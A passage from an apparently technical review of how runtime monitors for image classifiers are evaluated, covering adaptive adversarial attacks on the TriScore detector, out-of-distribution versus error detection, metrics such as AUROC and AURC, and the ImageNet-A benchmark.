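The attack's success also depends on the choice of λ. At λ = 4, the attack puts so much weight on evasion that it hardly changes any labels, and the share of undetected errors falls to roughly the network's ordinary error rate. A tester who tried only λ = 2 would have found this adaptive attack less harmful than the plain one on three of the four networks, and might have called TriScore robust. Even the highest figures are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, because the attack ran once per image, for 40 steps, with the same λ for every image.

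The results for λ = 0 do not match those of the fixed test. If the plain attack made nearly every label wrong, as such attacks usually do, TriScore must have flagged about 84% of the altered images on Swin-T, compared with 6.8% in the fixed test. The fixed test includes gentler attacks such as DeepFool, but these cannot fully explain the gap, because even its many-step attacks gave AUROCs too low for an 84% detection rate. Results for the energy score also conflict. On ResNet-50, Gursoy and Mansard report an AUROC of 49.37% against PGD, while Lorenz and colleagues measured 0.12% at the same budget. The two papers agree closely on FGSM, with 73.49% and 74.42%. Neither paper explains the PGD difference, but results against a "standard" attack evidently depend a great deal on how the testers ran it.

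Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it, and they limit their claim to attacks on the classifier alone. They add that other detectors share this weakness. Five simpler ones, including energy, GEN and the softmax baseline, accepted at least 99% of the same altered images, although the attack had not targeted them.

### Counting undetected errors

The share of images that are both misclassified and undetected is a better measure of a runtime monitor than AUROC, partly because a monitor has to work at one threshold. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 80% against some attack. The first scores 80% of the altered images above every ordinary image and the rest below every ordinary image. The second scores every altered image above exactly 80% of the ordinary ones. If the threshold flags 5% of ordinary images, the first detector catches 80%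 of the altered images and the second catches none.

AUROC also ignores whether the classifier's label is wrong. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests, FGSM changed the label of only 59.21% of CIFAR-10 images. If the other images stayed in the test, detectors lost points for accepting images that the classifier still labelled correctly. The joint measure instead follows Guérin and colleagues in judging a detector by the wrong predictions it catches, and applies this rule to altered images.

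The measure does not count false alarms on altered images, because the 5% limit on false alarms applies only to unaltered photographs. A monitor that flagged every altered image would therefore get a perfect 0%, even if most of the labels were still correct. An attacker who wanted to shut the system down could exploit those false alarms. Gursoy and Mansard also did not test TriScore on altered photographs of unknown classes. Every label for those photographs would be wrong, so the measure would be the share of images accepted.

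### Two rules for the same altered image

TriScore's results also depend on whether altered photographs of known classes count as ID or OOD, which researchers dispute. Gursoy and Mansard count them as OOD and want the detector to flag them, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues count them as ID and want it to accept them. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) follows the second rule for factory inspection, where an altered picture of an undamaged product should still pass as normal. The table shows how each rule scores the four possible outcomes, alongside the joint measure.

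| Outcome for the altered image | If it counts as OOD | If it counts as ID | Joint measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, label wrong | Right | Wrong | No undetected error |
| Flagged, label correct | Right | Wrong | No undetected error |
| Accepted, label correct | Wrong | Right | No undetected error |
| Accepted, label wrong | Wrong | Right | Undetected error |

The second rule gives full credit for the last outcome, which is the most dangerous if people act on the label. The first rule penalises the third outcome, which is harmless.

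The same detector can therefore look excellent in one paper and useless in another. A detector whose score did not change under any small alteration would be ideal under the second rule, because its AUROC would be the same with and without an attack. In TriScore's fixed test, it would get an AUROC of about 50%, because altered and ordinary photographs would have the same distribution of scores. TriScore's AUROC of 62% in that test shows that its signals react slightly to attacks, which is a fault under the second rule.

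Lorenz and colleagues set out to clarify the definitions, but their paper uses both rules. They distinguish attacks that target only the classifier from attacks that target the detector, and they study the first kind. They adopt the rule that a change which preserves an image's meaning also preserves its membership, so x and x + δ are either both ID or both OOD. Attacked photographs are therefore, as they say, altered versions of ID data and do not come from a completely different distribution. In their results, however, a detector does well only if it flags those photographs as OOD.

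They also add to the definition the condition that the attack must change the classifier's attention map, a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction. A detector could then look for a changed map without treating the picture as a new kind of object. But DeepFool changed the label of every image in their tests while barely changing the map for many of them, so a changed map is not a reliable sign of a wrong label.

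### Adaptive testing since 2017

Earlier work on detecting adversarial examples gave reason to expect the gap between TriScore's two results. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten detectors, many of which failed even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. The detectors relied on properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples from natural images, but Carlini and Wagner found that these properties were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

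*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been fully specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and obeys only the limits of the threat model, such as the perturbation budget. The paper also suggests running many attacks and counting the most damaging one for each image. TriScore's fixed test instead averages over ten attacks, so an image can still count mostly in TriScore's favour even if one attack gets it past the detector.

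*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although almost all the developers had run adaptive tests. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Other tests optimised a poor proxy for a successful attack, so even a perfect search could have missed one. Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the developers' own. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

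This history is a reason to doubt one of Gursoy and Mansard's ideas for future work, which is to add randomness to TriScore's gate or make it non-differentiable so that an attacker has no clean gradient to follow. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the 13 defences, was designed to destroy the network's useful gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented it.

Khan and Krawczyk's paper shows how hard it can be to interpret an adaptive test that a defence survives. Their detector compares small patches of a new picture with patches from a few pictures of undamaged products, using features from DINOv2. As a defence, it shifts the picture by random amounts, takes the median result and passes the features through a small network trained to undo attacks. The standard attack ignores the defence, while the adaptive one works through every part of it. Both make normal products look damaged and damaged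 ones look normal, within a budget of 8/255. With four reference pictures, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Defended, no attack | Undefended, standard attack | Defended, standard attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

The defence clearly helps against the standard attack. The evidence is too weak to support Khan and Krawczyk's further conclusions that the defence holds under adaptive attack and that this rules out gradient obfuscation. On VisA, the attacker who knew about the defence did slightly less damage than the one who did not. As with the adaptive attack on ROSS, this suggests that the adaptive search missed some damaging changes, and it may have missed many more on all three datasets.

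### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered image is only slightly easier than labelling it correctly, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. His definition of success is close to the joint measure but stricter. A system that may reject images is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

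Given such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is equally robust at half the distance. For an incoming image x̂, it works as follows:

1. Run the original system. If it accepts x̂, use its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an image the system accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find a different image x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so its label is correct too.

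Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can serve as a detector at ε if it rejects every image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2.

The search in the second step would take far too long on a real network for the construction to be a practical classifier. Another objection is that a robust but very slow classifier might be much easier to create than a fast one. Tramèr replies that the known obstacle to robustness is a shortage of training data, not of computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones, and his construction needs no extra training data. He admits that the question is unsettled. Systems with mathematically guaranteed error rates provide some support.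 On CIFAR-10, one detector has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and a classifier without a reject option has 39% at 4/255.

The theorem lets readers check whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector from Lee and colleagues' 2018 paper. Its results implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 10/255, when the best real one reached 59%. Tramèr attributes such figures mainly to most of the developers not having used adaptive attacks. He could check only papers that reported error rates at a threshold, because an AUROC alone gives no useful bound. The theorem also covers only altered images of known classes, so it does not apply to attacks like Fort's, which start from images of unknown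 classes.

Tramèr's argument applies to TriScore. On Swin-T, the network mislabelled 19.0% of unaltered photographs, TriScore flags about 5% of them, and the attack on the classifier alone produced 16.3% undetected errors. Together, these failures affect at most about 40% of photographs. If that attack were the worst possible, the system would be robust on about 60% of photographs at 4/255, which implies a classifier with about 60% accuracy under attack at 2/255. The adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 55% at only 1/255. Newer ones may do better, but nobody would expect 60% at 2/255 from an ordinary Swin-T, so the 16.3% was suspect even before the adaptive attack raised the rate of undetected errors to 99.3%.

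## A perfect novelty detector that still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that runtime monitors should be judged by the errors they catch. To support this, they simulated a perfect OOD detector and counted the classifier errors it would miss.

### Training distribution and model scope

Write ŷ(x) for the label a classifier gives to an image x, and y(x) for the correct label. Guérin and colleagues define the classifier's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly:

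D_f = {x : ŷ(x) = y(x)}

A perfect out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor flags exactly the inputs outside D_f, while a perfect OOD detector flags exactly those outside D_ID, the set of inputs that come from the training distribution. D_f depends on the particular network, so retraining the network changes which images the OMS monitor should flag. D_ID depends only on the task and the training data.

A classifier can be right about an out-of-distribution (OOD) image and wrong about a familiar one. For example, it may correctly label a truck in a photograph much brighter than any in its training set. An OOD detector that flags this photograph reduces availability by making the system discard a correct answer. The classifier may also mislabel an ordinary photograph of a cat, and an OOD detector that accepts the photograph lets the error through. If all OOD images come from classes absent from the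 training set, the classifier cannot label any of them correctly, but it can still mislabel familiar images.

D_ID also has no clear boundary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. Any factor chosen as the start of "OOD" would be arbitrary. One could instead call a set of images OOD once accuracy on it falls below some level, but that rule can't determine whether a single image is OOD. D_f avoids this problem as long as people agree on the correct label, but they may disagree if an image is too damaged to tell whether it still shows a dog.

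### Simulating the perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID datasets and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained test images altered by FGSM, DeepFool or PGD. They tested all 27 pairs on two networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, which gave 54 scenarios.

The perfect detector was easy to simulate because the source of each image was known. It flagged every image from the OOD set and accepted every image from the ordinary test set. Comparing its flags with the classifier's errors gives recall, the share of all errors that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged images that are errors.

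For new classes, precision was always 1, but the median recall over the 18 scenarios was below 0.93. In most scenarios, a detector with an AUROC of 100% would have missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower for changes in appearance and for attacks. Precision also fell for these shifts, because the classifier still labelled many of the altered images correctly.

Simple arithmetic explains these results. Suppose the test contains n familiar images, the classifier labels a share a of them correctly, and it makes e errors on the OOD images. The perfect detector catches all e errors and none of the others, so:

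recall = e / (e + (1 − a)n)

The ResNet-34 above makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images and 4,480 on the same images brightened by a factor of 3. A perfect novelty detector flags all the bright images and none of the ordinary ones, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, a recall of 87.7%. Its precision is only 44.8%, because the model classifies the other bright images correctly. With 10,000 images of new classes instead of the bright ones, recall would be 94.1%. The detector would still miss the same 630 errors, but they would be a smaller share of the total because the model gets every new-class image wrong.

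Recall therefore depends heavily on how many novel images the tester includes. The next table assumes 10,000 familiar images classified with 95% accuracy, which means 500 errors.

| Novel images added | Errors in total | Errors caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,500 | 10,000 | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 66.7% |
| 100 | 600 | 100 | 16.7% |
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% |

In every row, 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong, the same rate as if the system had received no novel images. Benchmarks usually contain thousands of novel images, while many deployed systems probably receive few. An attacker can make the mix worse by sending only familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect novelty detector would catch none of them. If the classifier is 95% accurate, about one ordinary image in 20 would work for this attack.

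Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: MSP, energy, ReAct combined with each of those two, the Mahalanobis score, and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything that falls outside them. The monitors ranked differently at detecting errors than at detecting OOD images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. The researchers set the thresholds of the other five monitors to give the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Doing so requires knowing the answers, which aren't available in operation, so the monitors' absolute scores are probably too high.

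Judging monitors by the errors they catch also suggests building them differently. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues excluded such images when building a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its mean recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while mean precision stayed at 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the scenarios.

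### Different best tests for novelty and error

Error detection and OOD detection have been linked since 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax baseline for both. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 93% for the classifier's errors and 96% for OOD images, and on CIFAR-100 the figures were 87% and 90%. Even though one score does well on both tasks, progress on one may not carry over to the other.

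In theory, however, the best score for one task is not the best for the other. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. If x comes from one of two known distributions, then for any given rate of false alarms, the test that misses the least compares a likelihood ratio with a threshold. For novelty, the ratio is

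p_out(x) / p_in(x)

where p_in and p_out are the probability densities of ID and OOD inputs. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses likelihood ratios for errors, based on the densities of the inputs that the model gets wrong and right:

p_wrong(x) / p_correct(x)

The classifier may usually get photographs of small, half-hidden cats wrong even when such photographs are common in the training data. They then have a low novelty ratio and a high error ratio, so no single score can rank them correctly for both tasks.

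Low density under p_in alone is not evidence of novelty either. Zhang and Wischik give an example in which the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow one with mean 0 and a much smaller variance ε². The average log density under the training distribution is

- −½ log 2π − ½ for ID data;
- −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for OOD data.

The OOD data have a higher average density than the in-distribution data because they cluster where the training density peaks. This may also explain why generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

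The novelty ratio requires p_out, which engineers seldom know, so they substitute a guess, such as a collection of other images. Even a good guess may become wrong if an opponent studies the detector and then changes p_out.

### Uncertain labels and distant features

Scores based on a classifier's outputs or features can be poor tests of novelty. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs of objects from several known classes with images from ImageNet-OOD, whose new classes look much like ImageNet's own. Logit-based scores such as MSP and energy had an AUROC of only about 60%.

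Classifiers can also be confident about novel images. On photographs of striped textures, every logit-based score did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks and several OOD sets, these scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

Feature distances did no better for the network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those three classes, but the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from them with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The network mislabelled every dog, so a detector that failed to pick out the dogs also failed to pick out those errors.

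A better formula could fix only part of this. Li and colleagues trained a classifier, which they call an "oracle", on the features of both ID and OOD images. They call its shortfall from 100% AUROC on new images "irreducible error". For ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer. "Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle was linear and a classifier with a curved boundary might do better.

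Real detectors also performed much worse than the oracle, partly because the Mahalanobis score includes uninformative directions, as Ren and colleagues had noticed. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the OOD images to choose those directions, and the choice did not transfer to other datasets. The directions that helped a small transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals.

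Adding outliers to the training data again helped only with images that resembled them. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

Such training can also cause new errors. When Li and colleagues used outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection for most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10 points on familiar objects with a changed appearance. An engineer who looked only at the new-class AUROCs would have chosen the network that makes more mistakes on those objects.

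One of Li and colleagues' examples is less convincing. A language model trained to say whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another was 96.3% accurate. Monitors using uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, and Li and colleagues count this as a failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of the accepted answers may have been correct, and by Guérin and colleagues' standard a monitor should accept correct answers.

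### New classes without a new style

Most OOD sets differ from the training data in both content and style, so a high score does not show which difference the detector responded to. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove the difference in style. They drew their new classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected the same way as ImageNet-1K's. They dropped every class that sits above or below a known class in the hierarchy ("frozen dessert", for example, includes the known class "ice cream"). They also dropped all living things, because the hierarchy is inconsistent for them. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six more removing doubtful images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Its main limitation is that it can't be used to test how well detectors recognise new animals or plants.

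They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and scored each on both tasks. In new-class detection, every ImageNet-1K image counts as ID. In failure detection, only images that the network classifies correctly count as ID, and the detector should flag the ImageNet-1K images it misclassifies along with the new classes. The table shows average AUROCs for seven of the nine detectors. Max-Logit uses the largest logit as its confidence, and ViM combines logits with features.

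| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source than ImageNet's. That lead disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of all nine detectors beats MSP by less than one point at finding new classes, and none beats it at finding failures. Among the first five detectors in the table, the one that did best on OpenImage-O is the worst at finding failures, and MSP moves from last place to first.

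Max-Logit beats MSP on new classes and loses to it on failures, although new-class images count as OOD in both tests. The reason is how it treats mislabelled familiar images. As Krumpl and colleagues' split of the ID images showed, the new-class AUROC mixes two comparisons, setting novel images against correctly labelled familiar ones and against mislabelled ones. The failure AUROC replaces the second comparison. Let c be the score of a correctly labelled familiar image, w that of a mislabelled one and o that of a novel one, with higher scores meaning less familiar. If b is the share of all errors that come from familiar images, then:

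failure AUROC = b · P(c < w) + (1 − b) · P(c < o)

A detector that makes mislabelled images look more familiar lowers w. This raises the new-class AUROC, even if the detector gets no better at recognising novel objects, because more novel images outscore the mislabelled ones. It also lowers the failure AUROC by reducing P(c < w). Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found this pattern. Max-Logit and MSP ranked the novel images almost identically, but Max-Logit gave the mislabelled ImageNet images more familiar scores.

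Newer detectors were also more sensitive to style. In one example, the classifier still identified an ostrich correctly, with 98% confidence, after the photograph was zoomed in, although the share of ImageNet-OOD images that ViM rated as less familiar than the photograph fell from 99% to 61.6%. On untrained networks with random weights, the detectors were close to chance on ImageNet-OOD, as they should be, because such networks have no training distribution. But they still rated blurred images as less familiar than ordinary ones and noisy images as more familiar. Some of what looks like novelty detection must therefore be a reaction to image properties, unrelated to what the network learned.

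### Judging the classifier and the detector together

Counting failures makes methods hard to compare when they change the classifier as well as the score, because each classifier makes its own errors and each method is in effect tested on a different set. A method could raise its failure AUROC by adding many obvious mistakes, even though this would make the system worse. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend a measure from selective classification, which treats the classifier and its detector as one system that may decline to answer.

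Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold on the confidence score raises coverage and usually raises risk too. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

Suppose a classifier labels four images and gets only its third most confident answer wrong. Accepting its one, two, three or four most confident answers gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, an average of about 0.146. If the wrong answer had been the least confident, the average would have been about 0.063, the best possible with one error in four. The difference of about 0.083 is due to poor ranking, and the remaining 0.063 is due to the error itself.

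In one of Jaeger and colleagues' comparisons, failure AUROC and AURC ranked two methods differently. ConfidNet, a network trained to predict the classifier's errors, had a higher failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than softmax confidence averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. But those runs also improved the classifier's accuracy, and the averaged confidence had a better AURC on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its average risk was 6.7%, compared with 7.27% for ConfidNet.

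Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from four research fields on photographs of wildlife, tissue samples and everyday objects, under several kinds of shift. No method beat the softmax baselines across the full range of tests. OOD methods outperformed the others mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data. The table compares softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis score on a pre-trained vision transformer, the kind of detector that Fort attacked. CIFAR-100 is the known dataset, and the figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000.

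| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen subclasses of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 219 |

The Mahalanobis score does better only in the last row, the pairing it first became known for. For unseen subclasses, such as a new kind of tree when "tree" is a known class, its average risk is more than twice as high. It probably rejects many of these inputs as unfamiliar even though the classifier labels them correctly.

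The softmax baseline may be even better than older papers suggest. Computers often round very high confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. When Jaeger and colleagues switched from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, the baseline's failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer rose from 85.85% to 94.90%. A new method's advantage over the 32-bit baseline might therefore come only from rounding error in the baseline.

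*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) follows Jaeger and colleagues in aiming to accept correct answers even when the image's appearance has changed, and to reject wrong answers whatever the cause. Earlier failure detection tests left out new classes, and earlier OOD tests ignored wrong answers on familiar images.

### Two thresholds in one system

If novelty and error need different scores, a system could simply use both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if the image passes one threshold for novelty and another for confidence in the label. They count every accepted OOD image as an error:

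selective risk = (accepted ID errors + accepted OOD images) / all accepted images

Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage of ID images, so their version of AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level. The table shows the results, multiplied by 1,000, with MSP as the confidence score. The CIFAR-100 classifier is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet classifier is DeiT-B, a transformer.

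| Novelty score added to MSP | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet near / far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 202.38 / 367.56 | 241.35 / 98.13 |
| Mahalanobis | 201.78 / 355.07 | 226.20 / 77.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | 197.30 / 334.68 | 229.33 / 79.05 |
| ViM | 198.39 / 321.09 | 231.73 / 81.86 |

On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis score cuts the average risk by 21% on far data and 6% on near data. On CIFAR-100, none of the novelty scores tested cuts the average risk on near data by more than 3%. A better training recipe, which includes mixed and distorted images, cuts that risk by 14% with maximum softmax probability (MSP) alone, partly by raising accuracy from 77.32% to 81.66%.

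A second score can never make these figures worse, because a tester can always set its threshold so low that it rejects nothing. The more important limitation is that the measure uses the thresholds that work best on the test images. In a separate experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then applied them to handwritten digits. The F1 score was 26.0 with both scores and 24.9 with ReAct alone. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have given 31.9 and 30.3. Using the wrong thresholds lowered F1 by about five times as much as adding the second score raised it.

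MSP remains hard to beat at finding errors on known classes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 detectors on ImageNet images that were corrupted, drawn in other styles or chosen because models get them wrong, with no images from new classes. On ViT-B/16, the average failure AUROC was 85.37% for MSP, 77.39% for energy, 49.39% for nearest neighbours and 42.31% for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score therefore rated this classifier's mistakes as more familiar than its correct answers more often than not.

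Shin and Kim's own detector, CANARY, does slightly better than MSP. Their explanation for the poor record of feature distances is that they mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which MSP already reflects. CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, and looks only at what is left:

r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the feature vector, μ is its average over correctly labelled training images, and the columns of V are the 512 directions. CANARY measures the distance from r(x) to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class and combines it with MSP using a weight tuned on ordinary ImageNet images.

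CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 test conditions across five networks, measured by excess AURC, the part of AURC due to poor ranking. The earlier finding that nothing beats MSP at detecting failures therefore no longer holds, but the gains are small. Average AUROC rose from 85.37% to 85.45% on ViT-B/16 and from 83.18% to 84.06% on EfficientNet-B4, where MSP was weaker. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch a confident error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. An attacker would try to produce such an image, but Shin and Kim leave attacks to future work.

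### Uses for novelty detection

OOD detectors have uses other than safety monitoring. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that new-class detection is useful for data collection and for systems that keep learning new categories. A system that searches for new animals to add to its list should not collect every dog it mislabels as a wolf. Max-Logit's tendency to rate mislabelled familiar images as familiar is an advantage for this purpose, so it is appropriate that this tendency raises its new-class AUROC.

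Some tasks have no classifier whose errors can be counted. Jaeger and colleagues mention anomaly detection, where the data may have no labels. When there is a classifier and the test concerns new classes, they propose leaving out the images from familiar classes that the classifier mislabels, so that the detector's treatment of them doesn't affect its score.

Error labels are also harder to get than novelty labels. A tester needs only images from outside the known classes to build a novelty test, but needs the correct label for every familiar image to count errors. Guérin and colleagues reply that researchers already have labelled test sets and can run the classifier on them. That works before deployment, but afterwards nobody knows which answers are wrong until a person checks them. A rising share of OOD flags can then give early warning that conditions have changed, even if it does not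 identify the errors.

The strongest objection to judging monitors by errors is that the scores depend on how common errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline ranked errors better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, yet the area under its precision–recall curve for errors was only 43% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62% on CIFAR-100. The area was smaller on CIFAR-10 because the classifier mislabeled only about 5% of those images, compared with about 21% of the CIFAR-100 images.

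Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images in error tests, which makes the result depend on their number as well. Testers can avoid much of this problem by reporting two miss rates at the threshold they intend to use. Let u be the share of errors on familiar images that the monitor accepts, and v the share of novel images that it accepts. If a fraction q of all errors come from familiar images, then the monitor misses this share of errors overall:

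q · u + (1 − q) · v

An operator who can estimate q from past use can calculate the expected miss rate. An opponent who controls the inputs can choose q, and so can raise the miss rate to the larger of u and v. For the perfect novelty detector, v is 0 and u is 100%, so the opponent can make it miss every error. For other monitors, the miss rate can exceed both u and v if the opponent can also choose which errors to send, or alter images until the monitor accepts them.

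## ImageNet-A and other failures on unaltered images

Ordinary photographs are an easy place for an opponent to look for errors that a monitor will accept. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched such photographs for mistakes by ImageNet classifiers and published two test sets of unaltered images. ImageNet-A contains misclassified objects from the classifier's training classes, and ImageNet-O contains objects from outside those classes that a classifier labelled with high confidence.

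### Choosing the images

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues used 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out rare classes and ones that tend to overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". They wanted glaring mistakes, like a Persian cat labelled as a candle, and not confusions between two breeds of terrier. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on the labels and tags that users had supplied, and then filtered them in three stages:

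1. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each photograph. If either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they discarded the photograph.
2. To vary the mistakes, they kept at most 15 photographs for each combination of true class and predicted class.
3. Graduate students picked out clear photographs that showed only one class.

For example, they started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The first stage left 8,925 and the second left 1,452. The students kept 80 of these, though they could have found hundreds more. The finished set has 7,500 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students could label about 90% of them correctly.

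ImageNet-O draws on the larger ImageNet-22K collection, with the 1,000 known classes removed. It contains 2,000 clear images, chosen by hand from those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class. These are the unfamiliar images that the softmax baseline (MSP) was most likely to accept.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-A

On ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, most classifiers are right at least 90% of the time. On ImageNet-A, the first results were:

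| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 trained with CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| DeiT-small, a transformer | 19.0% |
| DeiT-base, a larger transformer | 28.2% |

Neither adversarial training nor training on ImageNet-A itself helped. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of the ImageNet-A images, and its accuracy on the other 20% was still below 2%. The mistakes evidently have many causes. Some come from backgrounds, such as snow, which leads the network to predict a shovel, and others from colour or texture. In a series of frames of one swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

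Accuracy has risen a great deal since 2019. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP on ImageNet-A. They don't give its accuracy there, but it follows from two numbers they do give, the AURC and the excess AURC. The difference between the two is the best AURC possible for a classifier with accuracy a, which is

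1 − a + a · ln a

For CLIP without any tuning, the difference is 0.207, so the accuracy is about 43%. After tuning on 16 ImageNet photographs per class, it is about 51%. (For ordinary ImageNet, the same calculation reproduces the 66.7% that they report for untuned CLIP.)

CLIP dates from 2021, so 51% is not the current limit. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its own model scores just below Perception Encoder and above SigLIP 2, two other recent general-purpose image models, on ImageNet-A. It still describes the benchmark as hard. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) extends this kind of test to outlining objects and answering questions about pictures. It finds that targeted fixes can improve robustness but often make models worse in other respects.

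### In-distribution images, out-of-distribution collection

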